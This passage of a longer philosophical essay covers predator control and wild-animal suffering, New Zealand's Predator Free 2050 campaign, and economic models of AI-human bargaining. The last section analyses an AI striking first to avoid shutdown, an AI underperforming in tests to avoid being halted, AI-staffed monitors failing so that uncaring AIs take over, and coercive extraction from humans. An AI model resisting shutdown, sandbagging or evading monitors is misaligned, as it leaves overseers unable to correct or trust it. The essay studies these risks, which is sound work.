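He proposes reducing predation either by sterilising predators so that a species gradually dies out, or by changing their genes so that their descendants eat plants. Sterilisation would largely remove the sentientist's worry about starving the lion, because living lions would go on eating gazelles until they died and no new lions would be born.

Some people object that stopping predators would be playing God. McMahan answers that humans could hardly thwart an all-powerful God. Believers also think it right to stop one person from hurting another, even though God could do so himself, so they need to explain why stopping predators is different. If there is no God, the choice is between letting blind natural forces decide and trying to do better. These replies answer the religious objection, but the secular version, that people are too ignorant and self-interested to be put in charge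 of nature, is still a reason to doubt that anyone will soon meet McMahan's condition.

Others object that a species has value beyond that of its members. McMahan grants this, but doubts that a lost species is irreplaceable. New species have always replaced extinct ones, and few people would want to undo an extinction that had made room for the first primates. He also imagines a rare carnivore that has no ecological importance and eats only the people of one remote region. Hardly anyone would sacrifice those people to preserve it. So human suffering can outweigh the value of a species, and he thinks animal suffering can too.

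The last step is the doubtful one. Someone can consistently value the Siberian tiger above the lives of deer but below the lives of people, because she may give people much more weight. McMahan can reply that a great deal of animal suffering must count for something, and that tigers would cause such suffering for as long as the species existed. The reply has force, but how much depends on how pains compare across species and how bad it is to lose the last tiger, and no one has a reliable measure of either.

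He does apply the argument to real tigers. Only a few hundred Siberian tigers remain, so he presumes that any ecological damage from their decline has already happened. People can let them die out or spend money to restore them to their old range. If restoring them would greatly increase the fear and pain of other animals, and no other predator would take the tigers' place, he sees a reason to let them die out, though other reasons could outweigh it.

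His other example is an island in Lake Superior, where the wolves were dying out from inbreeding and the moose were multiplying. Three ecologists had argued for bringing in new wolves to keep the ecosystem healthy. McMahan noticed that they never mentioned the suffering of the moose, and thought it would be better to limit the herd by sterilisation once a good method existed. He conceded that without wolves or sterilisation, the moose might suffer more, from hunger. The US National Park Service moved 19 wolves to the island in 2018 and 2019.

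Contraception already works on some small herds. Since the 1990s, rangers on Assateague Island, off Maryland, have fired contraceptive darts at wild horses to limit the herd's size. The horses number in the dozens and live on a narrow island, whereas more than a million wildebeest migrate across the Serengeti.

### Lions that eat straw

The prophet Isaiah looked forward to a day when the lion would eat straw like the ox. In *Reprogramming Predators* (2009), David Pearce, a British philosopher who wants to abolish all suffering, proposed a technical way to bring this about. He would use contraceptives to let most carnivores die out and rewrite the genes of the rest to make them peaceful, so that tourists could still see lions.

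Making lions herbivores would require extensive changes to their bodies and instincts. Cats have teeth for cutting meat and a short gut, and they rely on animal tissue for several essential nutrients that other mammals can make for themselves. At some point people might reasonably ask whether the result was still a lion or a new kind of herbivore. Anyone who objects to losing the species might therefore find this no better than extinction.

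Engineers might use a gene drive to change a whole wild population. An ordinary gene passes to about half of an animal's offspring, but a drive copies itself from one chromosome to its partner, so nearly all the offspring inherit it. It can therefore spread even if it doesn't benefit its carriers. This makes it powerful but hard to recall, and a mistake could spread to countries that never agreed to the experiment.

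Suppose it worked, and the lions began eating grass. The gazelles would then have no predators, but they would compete with the lions for food, so the herd would level off at a smaller size and be just as hungry. People would still need to control births among both the gazelles and the lions.

For this reason, more recent writers have tended to focus on births rather than predators. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng pointed out in 1995 that many species produce enormous numbers of young, nearly all of which soon die. A cod can lay several million eggs, and if the population is stable, only about two of a pair's offspring will survive to breed. If the young fish can suffer, turning their predators into vegetarians would mostly change how they died. In *Wild Animal Ethics* (2020), the philosopher Kyle Johannsen argues that people have a collective duty to research safe ways of helping wild animals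 on a large scale, and considers genetic engineering as one option.

Research is much easier to defend than release. It costs little compared with what people spend on harming animals, and it might show that the whole project is hopeless. But people who have spent thirty years developing a gene drive will probably want to use it, so a sensible programme would have someone else decide whether to release it.

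### Not harming, rescuing and reforming

Ritchie's argument combines a duty not to harm wild animals with duties to rescue them and to reform nature, but the first duty can hold without the other two. It does not require people to do anything about lions. A person can respect it by not shooting gazelles for fun and not draining the river they drink from. If gazelles' rights impose only this duty, premise 1 is false. The Welsh proposal on hares includes only the duty not to harm.

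A duty to rescue applies to a nearby animal when helping requires little sacrifice. A guide who finds a gazelle stuck in mud has a good reason to pull her out. It makes less sense to pull her away from a lion. The lion will still be hungry and will probably kill another gazelle that night, so the guide will mostly have changed which gazelle dies.

This helps explain why the child's case is different. Driving a lion off a child achieves far more than driving one off a gazelle, whether or not anyone was to blame for the attack, because it does not normally lead to another child's death. But this is not the whole explanation, since people would shoot a lion that hunted children without much regret even if it could eat nothing else, and few of them would do the same to save gazelles. They must also think that a child has more to lose, or that she has a higher moral status. Singer would accept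 only the first of these reasons, while Kagan could accept both.

A duty to reform nature is much more demanding, and the herd example suggests that people are not yet in a position to have one. To improve on the lions, they would have to control births across whole landscapes for as long as there were gazelles. But some decisions about predators, such as whether to bring wolves back to an island, cannot wait for better science. McMahan is surely right that the suffering of the prey should count in these decisions, even if it does not settle them.

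Ritchie's cat is an easier case than lions or his thrushes. Her owner can feed her without letting her hunt, and keeping her indoors at night will have little effect on the countryside. Ritchie offered the idea of restraining her as an absurdity, but several Australian councils now impose curfews on cats, though to protect native wildlife rather than mice.

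## New Zealand's campaign against introduced predators

New Zealand's government wants to rid the country of every rat, possum, stoat, ferret, weasel and feral cat by 2050, mainly to save the native animals they eat. The programme, Predator Free 2050, is probably the most ambitious attempt anywhere to protect prey by removing predators.

Until people arrived about 750 years ago, the only land mammals in New Zealand were bats. The main predators of native birds were other birds, which hunt by sight. The current national strategy, the Department of Conservation's *Innovate for a predator-free New Zealand* (2026), explains that many native animals therefore evolved to freeze or blend in, and many became flightless. Keeping still does little to protect a chick from a stoat, which can find it by smell. Polynesian settlers brought the kiore, or Pacific rat. Europeans later brought two more kinds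 of rat by accident, possums for their fur, and stoats to kill the rabbits they had also brought.

### The campaign in 2026

When Predator Free 2050 began in 2016, feral cats were not on its target list. In 2025 the conservation minister, Tama Potaka, proposed keeping them off the list while research continued (Office of the Minister of Conservation, *Next stages of the Predator Free 2050 programme*). By November he had changed his mind and was calling them "stone cold killers" (1News, *'Stone cold killer' feral cats added to Predator Free 2050 strategy*, 2025). The March 2026 strategy officially added feral cats to the list, though pets and strays are exempt.

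The Department of Conservation's *What you need to know now feral cats are on the Predator* (2025) reports that over 90% of 3,398 public submissions supported listing feral cats or managing cats better. The figure does not come from an opinion poll, and 2,495 of the submissions came through a template from the Predator Free New Zealand Trust, which campaigns for the programme, according to the summary of submissions to the Department of Conservation's *Innovate for a predator-free New Zealand* (2026). In July 2026 the department was about to introduce online permits to make it easier to trap feral cats on conservation land, according to the Otago Daily Times' *Permit system for feral cat trapping to be rolled out* (2026).

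The Department of Conservation distinguishes suppression, which keeps predators scarce for as long as people keep killing them, from elimination, which removes all resident predators from an area and catches newcomers before they breed. The department's *Review of progress against the PF 2025 goals* counts over 2.5 million hectares under sustained suppression, about 9% of the country. Predator Free 2050 Limited, the Crown-owned company that funded large projects, reported in 2025 that those projects had cleared resident possums, rats and mustelids (stoats, ferrets and weasels) from 122,110 hectares, less than 0.5% of the country.

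The programme met two of its seven goals for 2025. The Department of Conservation's *Predator Free 2050 National Action Plan 2026–2030* says that nobody yet knows of an achievable path to national eradication.

Money is another obstacle. One early study estimated the cost at 32 billion New Zealand dollars, though the company's chief executive said in Te Waha Nui's *Predator Free 2050* (2024) that the estimate had since more than halved. The government had invested over $300 million by 2021 (Scoop), and communities had added more than $164 million by March 2025 (Scoop, *Boots On The Ground Make A $164M Footprint*). In 2025 the government decided to close the company, whose running costs took up about 60% of its basic funding. It has since promised $10 million over five years for Auckland (New Zealand Government, *$10m to accelerate predator free in Auckland Tāmaki Makaurau*, 2026) and $5.5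 million for Wellington. These sums will pay for useful trials, but they are tiny compared with even half of the original estimate.

### What it has done for kiwi

The clearest success is the Fiordland tokoeka, a kind of kiwi from the far south-west. The strategy reports that 60% of its chicks now survive, up from none, thanks to predator control. Because this is a before-and-after comparison, changes in weather or food supply could explain part of the improvement, but hardly all of it. Conservationists give similar figures for kiwi across the mainland. About 5% of chicks reach breeding age without predator control, while 50–60% survive their most dangerous months with it. Stoats kill most of the chicks, but a kiwi that reaches about a kilogram can usually fight one off.

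Whether a kiwi population grows or shrinks depends heavily on how many chicks survive. Suppose a valley has 200 adult kiwi, and each year 10 adults die and 50 chicks hatch. The population holds steady if 10 chicks, or 20%, reach adulthood. If none do, it shrinks by 5% a year and halves in about 14 years. If 60% do, the valley gains 30 adults and loses 10, so the population grows by 10% in the first year.

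Most kiwi populations are far smaller than the forest could feed, so a chick that escapes a stoat has a good chance of a long life. The invented gazelles did not benefit in this way when the lions were removed, because they soon began to starve instead. The campaign can give New Zealand many more kiwi, but once the forest holds as many as it can feed, deaths will have to match births again and most chicks will die before they grow up.

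### How the predators die

Nobody knows how many predators the campaign has killed, since nobody can count the animals that die of poison in the bush. Trappers do keep records, and Kiwi Coast (2025), a network of conservation groups in Northland, reported that its members trapped 120,520 animals in 2024 and nearly a million in the twelve years since it began.

The Department of Conservation says that trapping, shooting and poisoning feral cats are humane methods that comply with the Animal Welfare Act. Research on animals dying of poison makes this hard to accept as a general claim. The main poison for remote forest is 1080, which helicopters scatter in bait and which stops cells from turning food into energy. In a study published in *Wildlife Research* in 2009, Kate Littin and colleagues watched captive possums after a lethal dose. The possums first seemed ill after about two hours, and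 many retched or vomited. They died after about eleven and a half hours on average, though they probably were not conscious for all of that time.

Anticoagulants such as brodifacoum are worse. They prevent blood from clotting, so the animal slowly bleeds internally. In an earlier experiment by Littin and colleagues, rats took about a week to die and possums about three weeks. An animal seems normal for much of this time but may then be weak and in pain for days. When researchers ranked the poisons used on possums by their effect on welfare, cyanide, which kills within minutes, was the least harmful, brodifacoum was among the worst, and 1080 was in between.

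A good kill trap is far more humane than most poisons. New Zealand's test guidelines require a trap to make an animal irreversibly unconscious within three minutes, and a widely used spring trap, the DOC 200, has passed for stoats and rats. But testing is voluntary, so shops can sell untested traps. Trappers would also struggle to cover all of Fiordland on foot.

The killing method affects whether the campaign can reduce suffering. Suppose a stoat takes five minutes to kill a chick. A trap that kills the stoat in three minutes causes less suffering than the stoat would cause by killing one more chick. If a predator suffers for nine and a half hours after eating 1080, it is in pain for as long as 114 chicks combined. Three days of illness from brodifacoum would equal 864 chicks. These comparisons ignore the years of life that chicks and predators lose, and assume that all kinds of pain are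 equally bad per minute. A stoat might well kill 114 small animals in its lifetime. It is much less clear that most possums, which live mainly on leaves, would ever cause that much suffering.

### The value of a species

Kiwi have no agreement with people or stoats and could not keep one. A contractarian can still support the campaign as an agreement among people. In the paper, the minister points out that tourism contributes $17 billion directly to the economy and warns that visitors may find "silent, dead and dying forests". Possums also spread tuberculosis to cattle, and cats spread toxoplasmosis, which makes sheep miscarry. These reasons resemble those for protecting birds that were useful to farmers, and the tourism reason would no longer apply if tourists lost interest in birds.

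A sentientist has to count the predators as well. The brushtail possum is a protected native animal in most of Australia and a pest in New Zealand, but it can suffer equally in both countries, so on this view its moral status is the same.

The main official reason for the campaign is the risk that native species will disappear, not mutual benefit or suffering. More than 75% of New Zealand's native reptile, bird, bat and freshwater fish species are threatened or at risk, and many live nowhere else. Stoats, by contrast, are common across Europe and Asia, and would survive as a species even if none were left in New Zealand.

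Holmes Rolston, an American environmental philosopher, defended this kind of reason in *Duties to Endangered Species* (1985). He argued that a species is a long-lasting line of life, and that people have duties to the line as well as to its members. Killing the last kiwi would be what he called "superkilling", because it would end the bird's life and also make it impossible for another kiwi ever to be born.

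A kiwi can be frightened or in pain, but its species has no experiences, so it is hard to see how anyone could wrong the species. The philosopher Elliott Sober suggested in *Philosophical Problems for Environmentalism* (1986) that people value species more like works of art. Losing a species can be terrible even if nobody has wronged it. This account seems better because it explains why rarity matters so much to conservationists, even though a rare bird feels no more than a common one.

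But the comparison with art also makes the reason look weaker, because few people would poison a thousand dogs to save a painting. A conservationist can answer that a kiwi species is worth much more than a painting, and that individual kiwi also have lives to lose. The case for killing predators is strongest where a species would otherwise die out, as with the kākāpō, a flightless parrot that depends on predator-free islands. It is weaker in a suburb where trapping mostly gives people more of a bird that is already common.

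### The critics and the conservationists

Some scientists and philosophers object to any killing of introduced animals. In *Summoning Compassion to Address the Challenges of Conservation* (2018), Arian Wallach and colleagues argue that conservationists should start from "first, do no harm" and treat every wild animal as an individual who matters, whether or not its species is native. Other critics, described in Kinship's *New Zealand Feral Cat Cull 2050*, blame the existence of feral cats on people who abandoned cats or failed to neuter them, and say that the government has "demonised an entire species".

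Conservationists reply that leaving predators alone also lets animals die. The minister's paper gives an estimate of 25 million native birds killed by predators each year. *Deconstructing Compassionate Conservation* (2019), by Matt Hayward and colleagues, argues more generally that refusing to kill introduced predators would often cause more suffering and death than it prevented. The responsibility that critics point to also supports intervention, since people who brought stoats to a kiwi's forest owe some repair. But today's stoats did not choose to live there, so people owe them at least a quick death.

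The Predator Free New Zealand Trust's *The tide turns* adds that killing feral cats ends the suffering of animals that humans have failed. This would be a good reason to kill them only if their lives were not worth living. The Department of Conservation describes feral cats as shorter-lived than pets but fitter and faster, so killing them does not seem to be a kindness.

A sentientist might prefer eradication to the milder policy of suppression because it could kill fewer animals over time. Suppose trappers on an island kill 1,000 rats every year and the survivors replace them. In 25 years they will have killed 25,000. If they instead removed all the rats by killing 3,000 in the first year, and then killed 50 stowaways in each later year, the total would be 4,200. The strategy makes a related point about cost when it promises to end the "never-ending cycle" of suppression. The argument from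 fewer deaths holds only if eradication succeeds. An attempt that killed nearly all the rats and then ran out of money would kill many animals and give native wildlife only a few good breeding seasons.

In *Predator Free 2050* (2018), Wayne Linklater and Jamie Steer argued that the national goal was not feasible with the available tools and drew attention from better ways to protect native wildlife. Their criticism remains fairly sound, because the department still has no proven plan for the whole country and does not fully understand what happens to an ecosystem when some of its predators disappear. Mice, for example, eat lizards and insects, and may multiply when there are fewer rats and cats.

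### Humane killing and fertility control

Most animal welfare organisations in New Zealand take a middle position. The New Zealand Veterinary Association backs the listing in *Vets support feral cats being added to the Predator Free 2050 Strategy*, while acknowledging that feral cats are sentient. The SPCA, the country's main animal welfare charity, supports protecting native wildlife but says that unnecessary suffering is unacceptable even in pest control. In its *Predator Free 2050 strategy review public consultation*, it asks the government to prioritise research on more humane methods.

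Sara Dubois and colleagues turned this position into a set of tests in *International Consensus Principles for Ethical Wildlife Control* (2017). Before controlling animals, people should see whether they can change their own behaviour instead. They should have evidence that the animals are doing serious harm, an achievable goal, and a method that causes the least suffering to the fewest animals. They should also judge the particular situation rather than rely on a label such as "pest". Trapping stoats around kiwi nests does well on these tests. Calling cats "stone cold killers" does not help to meet any of them, and national eradication has not yet been shown to be achievable.

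Less painful poisons would help. One called PAPP stops blood from carrying oxygen and usually makes stoats and cats unconscious within about an hour. But the department says no poison is specific to carnivores, and it is also developing a meat bait containing 1080 for cats and stoats. The new bait may reach animals that avoid traps, so the programme could save more birds while causing its targets more pain.

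Alley Cat Rescue (2026), an American charity, wants New Zealand to trap, neuter and release feral cats instead of killing them. It sent a letter signed by 178 scientists, vets and animal control experts, who called eradication inhumane and impossible. Neutering could well reduce the number of strays in towns, where volunteers can catch most of them and people can stop abandoning more. It would do little for wildlife in remote places, because a neutered cat still hunts. One feral cat killed 102 short-tailed bats within a week in 2010, and releasing a cat like that means putting its life ahead of the bats' lives.

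A contraceptive in bait could reach more animals, and might eventually reduce predator numbers without slaughter, as McMahan had in mind. The department has not got that far in its research, but by 2030 it hopes to have shown that some method other than a poison or a trap could work. Waiting for such a method would be risky for a kiwi population with no surviving chicks, but the prospect is a good reason to fund the research now.

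### Guardianship

Māori thought offers a different basis for duties to birds and forests. *Kaitiakitanga*, usually translated as guardianship, is the duty of a particular community to look after a particular place and what lives there. The Waitangi Tribunal's *Ko Aotearoa Tēnei* (2011), a report on a claim by six iwi (tribes), traces this duty to kinship. People, birds, trees and rivers share a genealogy, so a guardian is caring for relatives.

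The anthropologist Merata Kawharu, who is of Ngāti Whātua and Ngāpuhi descent, argued in a 2000 article that "guardianship" is too narrow a translation of kaitiakitanga, which also involves resource use, hospitality and reciprocity. A forest provides people with food and medicine, and in return they keep it healthy for their descendants. Unlike Gauthier's bargainers, they do not suppose that the forest could otherwise withhold anything. This reciprocity is closer to fair return, but the relationship comes first, and a guardian would not abandon a bird because it had stopped being useful.

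Guardianship does not determine which animals should be killed. Many Māori support the campaign, and hapū (clans) and iwi lead four of its large projects. One of these, Tū Mai Taonga, has become the biggest employer on Aotea (Great Barrier Island). Eight Māori and Moriori organisations made submissions on the new strategy. According to the department, most wanted more species on the target list, and they asked for proper funding and real authority over the work, not just a chance to help.

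The kiore, a rat that came with the ancestors of Māori, who ate it, is the hard case. For some iwi it is a *taonga*, a treasure they have a duty to protect, but it is also on the government's list because it eats native insects, lizards and seabird chicks. Ngātiwai, an iwi of the Northland coast, opposed removing kiore from islands in its area, and the department agreed to leave some on the small island of Mauitaha. The national plan now includes a commitment to discuss options for managing kiore, but no jointly agreed approach. A biologist who asks only whether a species is native will treat the kiore like any other rat, but a guardian may also ask how it came and who is responsible for it, which seem fair questions about the possums too.

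### The falcon and the stoat

Protecting prey is clearly possible on islands and on some parts of the New Zealand mainland, and many sensible people think it worth doing. By 2024, 29% of New Zealanders had trapped introduced predators, and kiwi chicks survive in places where they used to die. This experience makes it harder to dismiss the protection of wild animals from each other so quickly as Ritchie did, who thought it too absurd to be anyone's duty.

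New Zealand's campaign doesn't show that anyone could or should remove lions to protect gazelles. The sea makes it possible to keep stoats off an island once they are gone, but the Serengeti has no comparable barrier. Stoats have been in New Zealand for less than 150 years, and its birds did well without them for millions of years. Lions and gazelles have lived together for a very long time, and nobody knows how to remove the lions without making things worse. Lions are also in decline, so a person who values species has a strong reason to keep them.

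New Zealanders also don't protect birds from every predator. The kārearea, a native falcon, is protected by law even though it kills tūī and other native birds, presumably causing them at least as much pain as a stoat would. Protecting the falcon makes sense if the campaign aims to preserve native species, but its supporters would have to justify it if the campaign rested on a duty to each individual bird.

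## An AI that still needs humans

Humans were the stronger party in all the earlier cases. New Zealand's falcons and stoats, for example, have no say in which of them people protect. Suppose instead that an AI system is one day more capable than people at most things and wants things they do not, where "wanting" something means reliably acting to bring it about, whether or not the AI feels anything. Suppose also that it still depends on people to mine its metals, repair its power lines and run the factories that make its chips. Humans could then stop work, an option that a laying hen lacks. The hope is that exchange alone would make them the AI's partners, with a say in the terms, even if the AI cared nothing for them.

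### Replacing one fight with many trades

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, make the most detailed case for this hope. They propose giving AIs the rights to make contracts, own property and sue, which corporations already have. Their proposal is for AIs of very roughly human ability, which could do enormous harm to people but could also lose a war against them.

Under current law, an AI is its owner's property. A company whose AI shares 40% of its goals has good reason to replace it with one that shares 80%, and the police and courts would back the company if the AI resisted. An AI that foresees this has a reason to strike first, since it cannot pursue its goals once the company switches it off. Threatening to punish the AI would do little to deter it, because it already expects to be switched off.

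Salib and Goldstein model this as a game in which each side either attacks, trying to disable the other for good, or leaves the other alone. If neither attacks, each gets 3,000. If only one does, the attacker gets 5,000 and the victim gets nothing. If both attack, the war destroys so much that each gets 1,000. Only the order of these figures matters. Whatever the other side does, each side does better by attacking (5,000 instead of 3,000, or 1,000 instead of nothing), so both attack. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and a treaty would not solve it, because the side that lost the war would be unable to sue for breach.

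An ordinary sale can have the same structure. If the buyer pays and the seller delivers, each gains 3. If only one keeps the deal, the cheat gets 5 and the other gets nothing. If both cheat, each gets 1. Without a court, both would cheat. If a court makes a cheat pay damages, each side gets 2 when only one keeps the deal, so both do best by keeping it.

A gain of 3 is small beside 5,000, but the two sides can trade repeatedly and fight only once. After 1,667 sales, each has gained 5,001. An AI might design a vaccine in return for computing time to spend on its own projects, then make a similar deal the next month. If both sides expect the trade to continue for long enough, neither gains by attacking.

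The argument does not assume that the AI can suffer or that humans are kind. Salib and Goldstein consider this an advantage because people have rarely granted rights out of generosity when that required sacrifice. They cite factory farming as an example. The AI would get rights because mistreating it would be inconvenient, which is roughly the reason Hume gave for justice among humans.

The argument has some gaps. Salib and Goldstein leave impatience out of their calculation and say that including it would generally just mean more rounds of trade. But with enough impatience, no number of rounds makes trading pay better than attacking. If each sale is worth 0.1% less today than the one before it, an endless series of sales is worth only 3,000, which is less than attacking pays. This may not matter much if humans and AIs trade thousands of times a day. A more worrying gap is that war is still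 a stable outcome after the change in the law, because a side that expects an attack gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing by trading. Contract rights therefore make peace possible, but each side still has to believe that the other will choose it.

The payoffs may also change. An AI could trade peacefully for years and attack once it could win with few losses, unless humans still had something to sell. Salib and Goldstein think humans might, even after AIs surpass them at every task. In their example, Alice is a tax lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour and could do her own tax return in half an hour. Betty, an accountant, would take an hour and charge $300. Alice still hires her, because doing the return herself would cost her $500 in lost work. Economists call this comparative advantage. In the same way, an AI devoted to finding prime numbers might pay people to look after its servers.

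Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that this is not guaranteed. Alice has a limited number of hours, while an AI can copy itself. Even if chips and electricity limit the number of copies, comparative advantage shows only that both sides gain from Betty's work at some price, which may not be enough to cover her groceries.

### What ants could sell

People who doubt that a powerful AI would trade with humans often point out that humans do not trade with ants. Grace (2023) thinks they have misunderstood why. Ants could do useful work that nobody can force them to do, such as cleaning the insides of pipes, driving pests off crops and carrying glue to cracks that people cannot reach. She guesses that a colony of a million could keep the floor of a small cafeteria clean for about $5 worth of food a day, whereas a human cleaner costs around $35 an hour.

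According to Grace, people cannot trade with ants because they cannot tell ants what they want or promise them anything in return. Ants may also lack the memory to keep a promise. Even a simple deal, in which the ants left the kitchen in exchange for a plate of honey in the garden, would suit both sides better than poison. The two farmers had the same problem with the hare. Since humans and AIs can talk to each other, a large difference in power would not by itself prevent them from trading.

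This is a good reply to the remark about ants. But the ants' wage in Grace's example depends on how well they could feed themselves by foraging, not on how much people value a clean floor. People could hire the ants for less if they first paved over the ground where the ants foraged. Ants can also do many things that humans can't. Grace accepts that humans will at some point be less useful to AI systems than ants could be to humans if ants could communicate.

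### Taxing instead of stealing

Thompson (2025), in *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, considers a harder case, in which the AI gives no weight to human welfare and may be strong enough to take whatever people make. In his example, the AI wants zinc that humans own, and it will buy the zinc if governments can punish theft at a reasonable cost. If the AI is too strong to punish but has rivals, people can move to a rival's territory, so it will let them keep some of what they make to stop them from leaving.

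Even an AI without rivals has a reason not to take everything people produce, because they would then produce less. Suppose they mine 100 tonnes a year. The AI could take all 100 this year and get only 10 a year afterwards, or it could take 40 every year. By taking everything, it gains 60 tonnes now but loses 30 in each later year. It does better by taking 40 if it values a tonne next year at least two-thirds as much as a tonne now. Thompson expects such an AI to be patient, because it need not grow old and die.

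He calls this AI a "rational autocrat". He applies the same reasoning to slavery, saying that a patient AI would give its human slaves food, healthcare and education if these raised the value of what it could extract from them. This would be better than extermination, but it would not be a partnership, because the AI would keep humans for what they produce, much as farmers keep laying hens. It would have no such reason to feed Sesha Kittay, who could never do work it valued, such as mining zinc.

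Thompson's last case is more encouraging, although he considers it the bleakest. The AI has only one chance to take anything. People produce just enough to live on and refuse to make more unless the AI pays them in advance. It cannot steal zinc that nobody has mined, so it pays if it is fairly patient. The humans then do as well, on Thompson's payoffs, as they would in an ordinary market, because they have something to withhold. But the AI in this model cannot force people to work, and Thompson's remarks on slavery suggest that a real one might be able to.

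He concludes that the worst outcome requires humans to have no sanctions and no escape, and the AI to be short-sighted. This omits the condition that human work must be worth more to the AI than what humans use up. Thompson supports that assumption with the argument from comparative advantage. If the assumption is false, the AI's patience becomes a danger, because a patient AI has more reason to accept short-term losses to replace people with machines.

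### Mohseni's model

A deal with AI can leave humans better off than war would, but worse off than they were before. Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, uses this distinction to test the hope that humans and AI will stay together because each needs the other. He takes the word "mutualism" from biology, where it means a relationship in which each species does better than it would without the other. Bargaining guarantees each party only its disagreement point, which is what it would get if no deal were reached, and a stronger party can push that below what the weaker one had before they met.

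In the model, humans and the AI divide one unit of resources. Humans get a share *x* and the AI gets the rest. The AI's independence, θ (theta), is the fraction of its productivity that it would keep without human help, from 0 (complete dependence) to 1 (complete independence). To get that help, it must leave humans at least an upkeep share, which is enough to sustain their work and institutions. Its care, α (alpha), is the weight it gives to human well-being relative to its own goal, also from 0 to 1. Mohseni calls a relationship an exchange mutualism if both sides would gain from it even at zero care, and a care mutualism if both gain only because the AI cares.

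AI also makes resources more productive in human hands. Mohseni measures human well-being as 1 − e^(−*sx*), where *s* is that productivity and *x* is the share of resources humans hold. Before AI, both *s* and *x* were 1, so humans are as well off as before when *sx* = 1.

Take a productivity of 5 and an upkeep share of 0.1, which are not Mohseni's own figures. Humans now need a share of only 1/5, or 0.2, to be as well off as before. With human help, the AI's output is proportional to 1 − *x*, and without help it is proportional to θ. An AI that does not care will therefore never give up a share of 1 − θ or more. A deal that benefits both sides exists only if

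θ < 1 − (the larger of the upkeep share and the share humans need),

which here means that θ must be below 0.8.

If θ is 0.7, the AI gains from any deal that leaves humans between 0.1 and 0.3, and humans are better off than before if they get more than 0.2, so a deal that gives them between 0.2 and 0.3 benefits both. If θ is 0.85, the AI will concede less than 0.15, so no deal it accepts can restore the 0.2 that humans had. Humans may still agree, because refusing could deprive them of their land or electricity, or lead to a war they would lose.

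Whether the condition holds depends on how much the AI needs humans, not on how capable it is. An AI that produces a thousand times as much gains a thousand times as much from human help, but it also gives up a thousand times as much with every share it concedes.

The table shows the deal the two sides would reach if they had equal bargaining power and the AI had no care. It uses a standard rule from the mathematician John Nash, which picks the division that maximises the product of the two sides' gains over their disagreement points.

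| AI's independence | Well-being humans lose if talks fail | Human share | Human well-being compared with life before AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | None | 0.25 | 112% |
| 0.7 | Half | 0.17 | 92% |
| 0.85 | None | No deal | 100% |
| 0.85 | Half | 0.11 | 68% |

In the second row, a deal that would leave both sides better off than before is available, but humans have so much to lose that they settle for less. Greater bargaining power on the AI's side makes this worse. Mohseni shows that if it has nearly all of that power, humans get little more than their upkeep or their disagreement point, whichever is better for them, even when the AI depends on them completely. He also tried 16,384 combinations of values. A mutually beneficial deal was possible in 62% of them, but the parties reached one in only 37%. (These percentages depend on the ranges he chose, and are not forecasts.)

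Humans might also have leverage because they can do damage. At an independence of 0.85, the AI would have reason to accept a deal that kept humans above their old level if it would lose more than 5% of its maximum output when talks broke down. C, the farmers' neighbour, could have used her box of matches to get grain in the same way. Mohseni does not count a relationship based only on such threats as mutualism, because the AI would do better if there were no humans. Threats also weaken as the AI grows. Damage equal to 5% of its output today will be only 0.5% once its output is ten times as large.

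### How long the AI would need people

Mohseni assumes that AI will become more independent as it becomes more capable, because it may learn to do all the work that people do, and robots may take over the mining and manufacturing needed to make its chips. He allows that new tasks for humans might keep appearing, in which case AI's dependence on humans might not end.

Some very unequal partnerships in nature have lasted. Mitochondria, for example, which supply most complex cells with energy, descend from bacteria that once lived independently. Mohseni replies that these relationships last because the stronger partner still needs the weaker one or controls its reproduction. A microbe called *Monocercomonoides* lost its mitochondria after it acquired another way to do an essential job they had done. The number of horses and mules in the United States fell by more than half once people had tractors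 and cars. The horses had worked as hard as ever, and the decline didn't require anyone to dislike them.

People might try to stop the AI's development while they still can. The AI could offer to keep today's terms if allowed to continue, but humans would have little reason to believe it, because it would later be strong enough to break its promise. Both sides might then lose the benefits of further progress. Mohseni therefore recommends binding AI to future terms while humans still have leverage, though he accepts that those terms would have to constrain an AI that may later outwit whoever enforces them.

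Humans would also have to know when to halt an AI. If they would halt any AI they knew to be highly capable, a capable AI would have a reason to do badly in tests, whether or not it cared about people. Mohseni concludes that hiding an ability is not in itself evidence of bad intentions, and that the decision to halt an AI should not depend on capability alone.

### How much the AI would have to care

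Once the AI can do without people and has nothing to fear from them, only its care can keep them above their old level. Mohseni calculates a minimum:

care needed ≥ κ*x*ₕ ÷ (κ*x*ₕ + *b*)

Here κ (kappa) is how much of its goal the AI achieves with each unit of resources, *x*ₕ is the share humans need (0.2 in the example), and *b* is their well-being before AI, about 0.63. To provide that well-being, the AI has to give up 0.2κ of its own goal. Its care must be at least 0.76 if κ is 10, 0.97 if κ is 100, and 0.997 if κ is 1,000.

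These numbers mean little by themselves, because they depend on the units used to measure human well-being and the AI's goal. The important result is the upward trend, which depends on the assumption that the AI's goals are insatiable, so that extra resources become ever more valuable to it compared with their value to humans. An AI that wanted to prove one particular theorem might have all the computing it could use and lose nothing by leaving the remaining resources to people.

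Growth might weaken the requirement in another way. If AI makes resources more productive for people as fast as it does for itself, people need a smaller and smaller share of them. When the two productivities are equal and the AI has all the bargaining power, the care needed stays at about 0.73 however capable the AI becomes. Mohseni replies that people will always need some land, food and energy, however much technology improves. That seems right, but it doesn't show whether an AI would want the land they still need badly enough to take it.

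Mohseni agrees on the main point with people such as Geoffrey Hinton, the AI pioneer who proposes that AI should care for humans as a mother does for her baby. An AI's dependence on humans can allow time to develop that care, but cannot replace it. The AI would also have to care about the right thing. If it cared about a measurable substitute, such as how satisfied people said they were, it would do less for them than its apparent concern suggested.

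Building one AI that cares about humans is also not enough. An AI that leaves resources to humans has fewer left to copy and improve itself. Suppose caring AIs leave humans 20% of their resources, uncaring ones leave nothing, and each type spreads in proportion to what it keeps. If monitors catch 60% of the uncaring AIs and take a quarter of what those AIs have, uncaring AIs lose 15% on average. That is less than the 20% caring AIs give up, so the uncaring type spreads faster.

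Stricter monitoring could reverse this, but Mohseni points out a danger in letting AIs monitor each other. Suppose the monitors come from the AI population, take half of an offender's resources, and would catch 90% of offenders if nearly all AIs were caring. The uncaring type dies out if it starts below about 56% of the population. Above that level, too few honest monitors remain, and the uncaring type takes over. Mohseni recommends choosing monitors from outside the population they watch. The result depends on his assumption that AIs which keep more resources spread faster. Developers and customers could prevent the takeover by reliably choosing caring AIs, which he counts as a kind of penalty on the others.

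### Which humans the AI would need

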